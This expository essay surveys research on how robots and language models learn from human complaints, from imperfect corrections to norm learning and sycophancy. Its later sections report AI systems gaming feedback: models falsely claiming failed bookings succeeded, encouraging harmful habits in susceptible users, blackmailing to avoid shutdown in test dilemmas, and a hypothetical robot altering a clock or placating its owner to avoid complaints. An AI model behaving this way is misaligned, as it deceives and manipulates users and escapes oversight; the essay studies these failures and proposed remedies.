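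Even a correct remark can mislead a robot that applies it to the wrong action. In *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2021), a simulated teacher sometimes missed a mistake or objected when the latest action was fine, perhaps because she had only just noticed an earlier mistake. An agent that assumed she always corrected mistakes immediately sometimes failed to learn the task and ended up acting almost at random. Another agent allowed that a correction might not concern its latest action, and it recovered much better. This agent was given the teacher's exact error rates, which a household robot would have to estimate. When the teacher's only fault was missing the less obvious mistakes, both agents learned equally well, because the corrections she did give were reliable.

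A correction that fixes some failures can cause others if it is applied too widely. Kwon and colleagues wrote a correction for a robot that sometimes failed to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. When they applied it to all 50 attempts, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successful attempts fail.

Bahety and colleagues' check gives some protection against wrong explanations. If the owner says "keep the mug upright" but the mug was upright all along, the penalty won't be higher before the takeover, and the system will look for another explanation. The system can still accept a wrong explanation that happens to fit the recording. After a limited number of revisions, it also keeps the last explanation even if the check has failed.

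A robot could also check what the person says before acting on it. In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that research on correcting robots usually assumes the correction is right. Their agent works in a text-only household simulation, where a simulated user tells it where an object is. It can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the user, and it chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty. In one example, the user says that the saltshaker is in a cabinet. The agent gives this a 50% chance of being true, and the penalty for a wrong decision is 1 point, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.1 for looking, so the agent opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

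Cheng and colleagues tested true and false versions of each claim. An agent that always looked was always right, because the test was designed so that looking reveals everything in the cabinet. An agent that also had information about where objects are usually kept checked less often and still judged almost 99 percent of claims correctly. Every method completed every task, but the methods differed in the number of steps and questions.

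A robot can't check a counterfactual by observation. If the owner says "I'd have slept on if you'd stayed in your dock", they are guessing, and in the earlier truck example, the robot's own estimate would be more reliable. But if the owner says "I wouldn't have minded at noon", the claim is about their own preferences, and the robot has good reason to believe it.

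## Turning one complaint into a rule for future action

Most complaints don't specify which actions the robot should avoid in future. If the robot vacuums upstairs while its owner is asleep and the owner says "you shouldn't have done that", the owner may object to all vacuuming, to vacuuming upstairs, or to being woken. If the owner adds "I wouldn't have minded at noon", the robot can infer that the objection was to the timing.

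Suppose the robot starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for these explanations. The owner complains with probability 0.8 after something they object to, and with probability 0.02 otherwise. The complaint is equally likely under all three explanations, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. But the robot also vacuumed upstairs at noon twice last week, according to its log, and the owner said nothing.

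| What the owner objects to | Starting probability | Chance of the complaint | Chance of silence after both noon runs | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vacuuming | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Vacuuming upstairs | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Being woken | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.98² = 0.96 | 0.96 |

The robot calculates the last column by multiplying the other three numbers in each row, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products. Suppose the robot earns 5 points for a clean carpet and loses 20 for displeasing the owner. Without the noon runs, it would estimate a 0.5 chance that the owner objects to vacuuming upstairs at noon. It would expect 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 points from vacuuming, so it would stay in its dock. The noon runs lower that chance to 0.04, which raises the expected score to 4.2 points, so the robot should vacuum.

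The owner's silence is weaker evidence if the owner may have been out. If there was a 50 percent chance of that on each occasion, the probability that the owner objects to being woken is only 0.73.

The robot also can't find an explanation that isn't on its list. For example, this owner may dislike noise before eight, whether asleep or awake. That would also fit the complaint and the lack of complaints about the noon runs, but the robot would wrongly run on the first morning the owner was up at seven. It could find out by asking, "Would it have been all right if you'd been awake?"

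### Choosing a remedy

Even if the robot is sure that the owner objects to being woken, it has several ways to avoid it. It can compare them by predicting what each would do on a typical day off. Here are some invented numbers:

| Plan | Chance of waking the owner | Points for the carpet | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum at 6:30 as before | 0.7 | 5 | −9 |
| Close the bedroom door first | 0.3 | 5 | −1 |
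| Use the quiet mode, which cleans less well | 0.2 | 3 | −1 |
| Close the door and use the quiet mode | 0.05 | 3 | 2 |
| Wait until ten | 0.05 | 4 | 3 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best plan on most days off. But if guests are coming at eight, cleaning the carpet at ten is no use, so the robot should close the door and clean in quiet mode before they arrive. A robot that had stored only "wait until ten" would clean too late.

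The robot can't read these chances directly from its log. If the owner closes the bedroom door mainly when they are already sleeping badly, closing it will look useless in the log.

### What to revise

The robot then has to store what it has learned, which it can do by revising its causal model, its reward function, an explicit norm such as "don't vacuum near sleeping people", or its policy.

If the robot revises its penalties when the mistake was in its causal model, its behaviour may not change. Suppose it already subtracted 20 points for waking someone, but its causal model had no link between the motor and the bedroom, so it predicted no chance of waking the owner. If it responds to the complaint by raising the penalty to 1,000, the expected penalty is still 1,000 × 0 = 0, and it will vacuum at 6:30 again. If it later learns that the noise reaches the bedroom, it will treat waking the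 owner as 50 times worse than it should, and it might then fail to wake them when a pipe bursts.

Conversely, if the reward function gives no weight to sleep, making the motor louder in the causal model won't help, because the robot still loses no reward when the owner wakes.

After a complaint, the robot can often work out what to revise, if anything, by checking what it predicted. If it thought the chance of waking the owner was 1 percent, it should suspect its causal model. If it thought the chance was 90 percent and started anyway, it should suspect its reward function. If it thought the chance was 10 percent and had good reason to accept that risk, it may have been unlucky, and one complaint isn't enough reason to revise either. Herlau's learner can't do this, since it adjusts only the penalty and takes its causal model from the designer.

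*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand of one another. In research it describes, people named the norms that applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom, and 95 percent of their answers were specific to the scene. "No vacuuming", which names no context, is therefore probably too broad. By this definition, "don't wake people without a good reason" is a norm, but "this owner likes quiet until ten" is a preference and belongs in the reward function. If the robot stores a preference as a norm, it may impose one person's habits on the whole household.

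If a norm is explicit, the robot can state it and the owner can correct it. The robot can also notice when two norms conflict, for example when it has promised a clean house by eight and somebody is still asleep. According to the same paper, an agent that has learned only which actions are best can neither state a norm nor notice such a conflict.

Changing the policy is the quickest option, and "at 6:30, stay docked" makes sense as a stopgap while the robot looks for the cause. But this rule leaves out the reason for the complaint, so it won't protect an owner who naps at three. If the robot calculates its policy from its causal model and reward function, the old behaviour will also return the next time it recalculates, unless it has changed the model or the reward function.

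### Training a policy on replayed episodes

A policy may be a neural network with millions of parameters, which nobody can edit by adding a line. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, train such a policy on counterfactuals. Their method, counterfactually guided policy search, repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and records what happens.
2. It infers the background factors of that episode from the recording.
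3. A planner replays the episode in the causal model with the same background factors but different actions.
4. The agent adjusts its policy to make the actions from high-scoring replays more likely.

If its owner complains about being woken, a household robot could infer that the owner was sleeping lightly, simulate the same morning with the door closed or a later start, and train on whichever change would have let the owner sleep. *WhatIf* proposes a similar update for robot arms.

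The usual alternative to replays is to train on situations that the model generates. With a perfect model, both methods give the same answer on average. Replays help when the model's rules are correct but the situations it generates are unrealistic. For example, a robot might accurately predict how noise travels but not what happens on a typical morning in this house.

Buesing and colleagues tested the method on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes three boxes onto three targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. At every step, each square of the 10-by-10 grid had a 90 percent chance of looking empty whatever it contained, so the agent had to work out the level from what it saw over many steps. The researchers gave the model the rules of the game, so it only had to learn what the starting levels were like.

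Levels that the model generated from scratch were often unsolvable, but those it inferred from a full 50-step episode were reliable. The researchers first used the inferred levels to estimate how well three existing policies would perform. The errors shrank as the model was given more of each episode. A standard method that reweights old data instead of replaying it was off by more than 80 percent for all three policies.

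New policies trained with counterfactually guided search did better than those trained on invented levels or on levels inferred from the first observation alone. They also beat a standard learner that had no model, though that learner didn't have the rules either. The paper shows these results in a graph without giving final scores.

The agent had help that a household robot would lack. Its inference model was trained on the true levels, which the agent couldn't see, and its planner used an expert policy that had already learned the game. Buesing and colleagues warn that poor inference could make an agent attribute a bad outcome to its own actions when the environment caused it. The agent would then be too optimistic about other actions. In the truck example, a robot that didn't consider trucks would infer with certainty that staying in its dock would have let the owner sleep.

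A robot that learns from complaints also has a sampling problem. The proof that replays are accurate on average assumes a fair sample of episodes, but complaints come mostly from mornings that went badly. In the truck example, the owner sleeps lightly on 70 percent of all days off, but on 96 percent of the days off when the robot vacuums and the owner wakes. A robot that replayed only these mornings would conclude that its owner almost always sleeps lightly, and would be too cautious. It needs to replay some of the mornings when nobody complained.

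### Restricting the robot with a guilt score

A robot can also respond to criticism without finding out what it did wrong. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, proposed a program that uses a number called guilt to restrict what a robot may do. They developed it for armed military robots but thought it could extend to settings such as elder care. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it in full and point out that the robot doesn't feel anything.

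Guilt rises when people criticise the robot, or when the robot finds that it did more damage than it had predicted. Each incident adds

guilt = a × (Σ weight × amount of harm + τ − θ)

- The sum runs over kinds of harm, such as civilian casualties and damage to buildings.
- a is lower for more important missions, so the same harm adds less guilt.
- τ depends on what the operator tells the robot.
- θ is a threshold that the designers set for each robot.

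Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, which is lower for more destructive weapons. When the robot's guilt value passes the limit for a class, the program disables that class for the rest of the mission. The value can't fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

In a simulated test, a robotic helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The deaths added 2 to the total, the error in predicting casualties added 50, and the error in predicting damage added 25. With a set to 0.75, guilt rose by 0.75 × 77 = 57.75, enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again did more harm than it had predicted. Guilt reached the maximum of 100, and the program disabled all the weapons. Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, so the test shows only that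 the program works as designed.

For a vacuuming robot, one complaint might disable the powerful motor setting and another might confine the robot to its dock. These restrictions take effect at once and require no diagnosis, which is useful if a repeat would be serious. But the program would impose the same restrictions after a complaint about a scratched skirting board, because its formula represents each complaint only as a number. The robot therefore can't learn that vacuuming at noon is fine.

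The program also doesn't correct the source of the error. In the simulation, the robot underestimated the damage twice, which suggests a fault in its causal model, but the program changed only its permissions. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but hadn't built it.

### Learning norms from sanctions

If many people or robots express disapproval, an agent can learn from complaints about others as well as about itself. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied this in simulated groups in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents can punish one another with a beam, and every agent receives a record of who punished whom and what the punisher saw. If an agent could have punished another but didn't, the record lists this as approval.

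Each agent trains a classifier on these records to predict whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agent gets a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else. Being punished reduces an agent's reward, so agents also learn to avoid whatever the group disapproves of.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games that reward groups for agreeing on a goal:

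- In one game, agents plant and eat red, green or blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green.
- In the other game, agents eat apples, which grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

In both games, agents are tempted to eat while others do the work. Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in total than groups without it, even after subtracting losses from punishments. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the other, so the improvement came from punishing different behaviour.

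But some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. If agents happened to plant blue berries early on and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned this as the norm and reinforced it. Robots that pooled complaints from many homes could go wrong in the same way. If early complaints came mostly from people who dislike any noise before noon, all the robots might stay quiet until then, even in homes where nobody minds the noise.

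The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. The researchers suggest the classifiers may have forgotten what the group used to punish, because successful punishment makes the behaviour disappear from the data. A household robot would face the same problem. Once it stops waking its owner, the complaints stop, and if it learns only from recent weeks, it may start vacuuming at 6:30 again. It should keep old complaints, and it shouldn't treat a lack of complaints after a change as evidence that the change was unnecessary.

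When agents in the pollution game learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, they did better than agents without a classifier but worse than those with access to the full record. A robot in a single home has even less evidence to learn from. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* adds that people rarely praise one another for following norms, and that an agent can learn a prohibition from disapproval only after someone breaks it. It therefore recommends giving robots an initial set of norms that they can update through instruction, observation and feedback.

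No people took part in the experiments, and the agents didn't calculate counterfactuals. The classifier learns which situations are associated with punishment, so it can mistake something that merely accompanies the cause for the cause itself. If the robot always switches on the landing light before it vacuums, a classifier trained on the owner's complaints about vacuuming might predict that the owner will disapprove of the light.

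### Language models that read about their failures

With a language model, the simplest approach is to leave the complaint in the conversation and let the model read it before it acts again. Whether this works depends on how the model responds to a record of its own mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this with error messages from software. Six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, had to complete office tasks by writing commands, such as one that looks up a contact. Gumaan measured how a failure changed the chance that the model would write the same command again:

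corrective gain = log P(command before the failure) − log P(command after reading about the failure)

A positive gain means the record makes a repeat less likely. The gain was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38. Among four possible commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If each model always wrote the most probable text, it would have exactly repeated the failed command in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure.

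To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the command. Most of the effect remained, since 83 percent of it came from having the failed command in the text, where the model could copy it. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, but replacing the command with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect. In a second set of tasks, where three of the models repaired programs, copying accounted for essentially all of the effect.

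Gumaan then let one model with about 500 million parameters attempt 24 tasks by itself, with different ways of handling its failures:

| What happened after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed commands that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The command and error stayed in the text | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed commands | 58% | 24% |
| A description replaced the command | 33% | 16% |
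| The system deleted the failure | 33% | 80% |
| The command stayed, but the system blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
| A description replaced the command, and the system blocked repeats | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repetition because the model received exactly the same text as before and, without randomness, made the same choice. A household robot that clears its memory every night would likewise start its motor at 6:30 again.

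Blocking repeats prevented one mistake but didn't help the model find the right command. The instruction raised the success rate, though its effect on repetition could not be distinguished from chance. Gumaan doesn't explain why the success rate rose.

These results apply most directly to a robot that runs a very small model on its own hardware. Within each family of models, the problem was milder in the larger ones, and today's leading models are far larger than those tested. Gumaan declines to predict at what size the problem would disappear. The feedback also came from software, and a person's complaint may work differently, especially if it doesn't repeat the command. Still, a designer can easily have the robot store "vacuuming on the landing woke the owner" instead of the command that started the motor, as a precaution.

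### Training a language model on a complaint

A complaint affects the model only while it stays in the conversation. Developers can make the lesson last by training the model on the complaint. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts training methods by how much of the feedback they keep, from the whole critique to a single number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that keeps more of the feedback by training the model directly on the words.

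*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) starts from actual complaints. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The assistant gives a longer answer, and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The method goes through the assistant's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and calculates

signal = log P(token, given the complaint) − log P(token, without it)

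If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. These changes in probability indicate which parts of the answer the user objected to. This is a form of credit assignment, but it isn't counterfactual inference in Pearl's sense, because the method doesn't calculate how the user would have reacted to another answer. The method also requires a model that improves after reading a complaint. Gumaan's small models often got worse after reading an error message, mainly because they copied the failed command from the text. The formula above avoids this copying by adding only the complaint to the text, not the finished answer.

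Training can also make a model apply the lesson too widely. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, give the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that simply has this sentence in its instructions tends to follow it in other situations as well. Their method uses a language model to turn the sentence into training examples:

- For requests that the feedback covers, the model revises its original answer, and training teaches it to prefer the revision.
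- For requests that look similar but aren't covered, training teaches it to keep its original answer. If a user wants only code in reply to Python questions, one such request is "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- For unrelated requests, training also preserves the original answers.

The trained model followed the feedback about as well as a model given the feedback sentence in its instructions, and overgeneralised 30 percent less. The similar but uncovered requests mark where the lesson stops, as the silent runs at noon do, but a language model invents them. It can guess that an email to a friend may contain emojis, but it can't determine whether this owner minds vacuuming at noon, so a robot should take such cases from its log where it can.

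### Training with reasons

An owner who adds "because I was asleep" gives the robot a reason as well as a complaint. Research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that reasons can make training much more effective. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model facing shutdown can blackmail an engineer to prevent it. The others offer chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

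| Training data | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

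Good examples alone helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test. Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like the test, although in the advice the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing a model what to do often isn't enough, and that the model also has to learn why.

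The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the better data also contained more careful answers. To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their findings and that their tests cover a limited range of situations.

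Nobody complained in these experiments, and a language model generated the reasons from principles the company had written. Whether an owner's reason would work as well is untested. Still, the results are a reason not to train a robot only on copies of the morning that led to the complaint, because it might learn to stay docked at 6:30 but still grind coffee beside a sleeping guest.

One complaint is also far less text than 3 million tokens, but a language model could expand it into many varied situations, as in Stephan and colleagues' method, each with an explanation of why the robot should or shouldn't make noise. If the robot has misunderstood the complaint, every example will repeat the mistake, so it should check its explanation of the complaint with the owner first.

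## Agents that avoid the complaint instead of the harm

A robot can receive fewer complaints without doing less harm. If its training penalizes complaints, it may learn not to vacuum at 6:30 a.m. But it may learn to hide the harm instead, for example by setting the bedroom clock forward so that the owner thinks it is time to get up. It may also placate the owner with an excuse and a cup of coffee, or vacuum early outside the room of a guest who is too polite to complain.

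### Two paths to the complaint

A causal diagram of the problem has two paths from the robot's action to the complaint:

- action → harm → complaint
- action → complaint

Waiting until ten prevents the complaint by letting the owner sleep. Coffee and the altered clock also prevent the complaint, but the owner still loses just as much sleep. If the penalty depends only on complaints, the robot has no reason to prefer either approach.

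Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of plans, that vacuuming at 6:30 wakes the owner on 70 percent of days off and earns 5 points for the carpet, while waiting until ten wakes the owner on 5 percent and earns 4. The designer would like to subtract 20 points for each waking, but complaints are easier to count, so the robot loses 20 points for each complaint instead. If a woken owner complains with probability p, the expected scores are:

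- Vacuum at 6:30: 5 − 20 × 0.7 × p = 5 − 14p
- Wait until ten: 4 − 20 × 0.05 × p = 4 − p

Vacuuming at 6:30 scores higher if p is below 1/13, or about 8 percent. The table's first two values of p are the reproach rates from the study of everyday conversation, and the third is invented.

| What the robot does if the owner wakes | p | Score for 6:30 | Score for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | −6.20 | 3.20 |
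| Gives an excuse | 0.21 | 2.06 | 3.79 |
| Gives an excuse and makes coffee | 0.05 | 4.30 | 3.95 |

If the penalty were for waking rather than for complaints, the robot would score −9 for waking and 3 for waiting in every row, so it would always wait. With the penalty for complaints, it does best by waking the owner and making coffee. For the polite guest, p is 0, so the robot avoids the penalty even without making coffee.

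### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can learn to avoid the complaint instead of the harm. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

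In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model told them about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In another setting, users described problems such as gambling or drug use. Some users, called susceptible, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from notes about their background and encouraged their habits, while giving the other users appropriate advice. The model also did this when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users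 what they want to hear, showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety training into the data. Even when it made up 75 percent of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the conversations about habits, it still learned to cause harm from borderline cases that the filter had let through.

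No real users took part, and a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that this can happen, but not how often it would. The researchers found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

A milder version of the problem has affected real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update, which reached all users on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

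The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believes that the ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI thus relied too much on user approval both in training and in deciding to release the model. It calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the change was due to the ratings.

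Removing ratings from the reward wouldn't be enough to prevent sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But this training used pairs of better and worse answers, so the study doesn't show what happens when users' own ratings become the reward.

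Placating people can itself cause harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for what they had done.

### Giving way to unfounded objections

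An agent can also placate people by agreeing with complaints that are wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a simulated student's correct solutions to 200 engineering problems. The student insisted that each solution was wrong and asked where the mistake was. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected between 1.6 percent (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50 percent (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the student's solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 percent of the problems but confirmed only 78 percent of the correct solutions.

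The student also said that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result. That would be evidence if it were true, so a model that hesitated wasn't necessarily flattering the student. The researchers didn't test how often the models would reject correct work when asked neutrally, so the rejections can't all count as sycophancy.

Giving way is sometimes the right response. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and measured both how often they abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. If a model is right with probability a before the challenge, abandons right answers at rate k and corrects wrong ones at rate c, the challenge changes its accuracy by

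(1 − a)c − ak

The challenge therefore helps if a is less than c/(c + k). With replies of up to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 percent and corrected 43.2 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. So a robot that has to answer a complaint at once may do worse than one that has time to think.

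Models may also concede only in words. In the longer test, OLMo 2 7B began about 80 percent of its replies with an apology or a phrase like "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7 percent of its right answers. A robot that did the same would apologize every morning but keep waking its owner at 6:30.

The benefit of a challenge may depend on the kind of question. Lee used multiple-choice questions, which a model can often work through again. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that when questions had short factual answers, challenges without new information made models abandon correct answers but didn't help them correct wrong ones. Some benchmarks count every change of position as a failure. *FIGS* (2026) checked 25 changes that one such benchmark had recorded in scenarios where the user's correction was justified, and found that 14 were correct updates.

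All these results come from language models. Evidence from robots is thin. *Robotic Sycophancy*, a review that calls the problem an emerging threat, covers only 23 studies. A robot that uses a language model could inherit the tendency, but its owner can see and hear what it does, so some harms may be harder for it to hide than for a chatbot.

### Ignoring the person's reaction

One proposed remedy changes the agent's objective so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by identifying "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's preferences, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. When the agent evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. The agent can still affect the delicate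 part, but doing so doesn't increase the reward it calculates.

In their example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective assumes in its calculations that the person stays on the path, so pushing doesn't raise its calculated score, and it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way.

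For the household robot, the objective should keep the path through harm and cut the direct one:

score = points for the carpet − 20 × P(complaint, given the harm from this plan and the default response to it)

If the default response to waking the owner is to do nothing, p is 0.8 whether or not the robot makes coffee. Vacuuming at 6:30 then scores −6.2 and waiting scores 3.2, so the robot waits. The remedy works in this example, but it depends on several choices the designer makes.

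The designer has to cut the right path. If the robot ignores every effect on complaints, including those that run through harm, it compares only the 5 points for cleaning the carpet early with the 4 for cleaning it late, and vacuums at 6:30. The designer also has to choose the right default. If the default is the robot's current habits, and the robot already makes coffee every time it wakes the owner, p is 0.05 and the robot again vacuums early.

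The causal model must also include the harm. If it includes waking someone but not the smell of an overheating motor, the robot will treat complaints about the smell as a direct effect of its action and ignore them. The objective is therefore least reliable for harms nobody foresaw, which are the ones a designer most needs complaints to reveal.

Even with the right path cut, the agent can still influence people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated article recommender, where users become more interested in the topics they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and it didn't make recommendations noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers also point out that experiments generally can't measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, so a designer needs a simulator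 or further assumptions.

### Separately collected approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes an agent that draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks a person to judge the other. The paper compares this agent with ones that, like TAMER, learn from approval of the action they have just taken.

Suppose the owner, on reflection, would give −1 to vacuuming at 6:30 followed by coffee, and +1 to waiting until ten. Coffee puts the owner in a better mood, which adds 3 to any rating that morning. The robot chooses each plan half the time.

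| Plan | Average rating when the robot asks about what it did | Average rating when it asks about a separately drawn plan |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum at 6:30 and make coffee | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Wait until ten | 1 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

In the first column, the robot learns to wake its owner and make coffee. In the second, the coffee raises both ratings equally, so waiting keeps its lead of 2 points. Farquhar and colleagues classify this method as a special case of theirs where the default action is another sample from the agent's policy.

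The method doesn't work directly on spontaneous complaints, because people complain about what the robot did, not about a plan it picked at random. The robot would have to ask extra questions, such as "Would you mind if I vacuumed at ten?", and the owner might get tired of answering them. The owner would also have to judge plans without experiencing them, and may not know whether a quieter motor would wake them.

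The separation also fails if the robot changes the owner's opinion of one specific plan. A robot that persuades its owner that early vacuuming is healthy will get higher ratings for that plan, regardless of what the robot did on the morning it asks for a rating.

### Checking the complaint against a causal model

The robot can instead treat the complaint as evidence and calculate whether its action caused the harm. In the first truck example, the owner would probably have stayed asleep without the vacuuming, so the robot should accept the complaint. If the owner rarely sleeps lightly, there is about an even chance that a truck would have woken them anyway, so the robot should look for signs of a truck before it changes its routine. This gives the robot a reason to resist unfounded complaints, which a system that simply agrees with its user lacks.

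This can also remove the reward for placating people. If the penalty depends on the robot's estimate of whether it woke the owner, bringing the owner coffee doesn't reduce it. The robot has to make the estimate even on mornings without a complaint, or it could still avoid the penalty by preventing complaints. The designer should train the causal model only to predict events accurately. If the robot could adjust the model to raise its own score, it might learn to attribute every waking to trucks.

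Looking is often more accurate than relying on the model. In the simulated household of Cheng and colleagues, an agent that judged a user's claims only by where objects are usually kept made 32 errors in 308 cases. An agent with the same knowledge that could also look or ask made 4. But these claims were about where an object was at that moment, and a robot can't check later whether a truck passed at 6:30 unless it kept a recording.

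### Explaining valid complaints away

A robot that trusts its causal model too much will dismiss complaints that should have corrected it. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that its motor is inaudible in the bedroom. If it's right, the owner wrongly blames it on 2 percent of mornings. If it's wrong, the owner complains on 50 percent. After one complaint, the probability that the motor is inaudible is

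(0.99 × 0.02)/(0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.80

The robot can reasonably doubt the first complaint. After a second one the next morning, the probability that the motor is inaudible falls to 14 percent, and the robot should accept that the motor is audible. But if it deletes each complaint it rejects, it will start again from 99 percent every morning and never learn. It should therefore keep those complaints, though no number of them will change its estimate if it starts at 100 percent.

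This calculation treats the two complaints as independent. If a neighbour's vacuum cleaner wakes the owner every morning, repeated complaints are weaker evidence against the robot. The robot could test whether it is the cause by staying in its dock for a few days.

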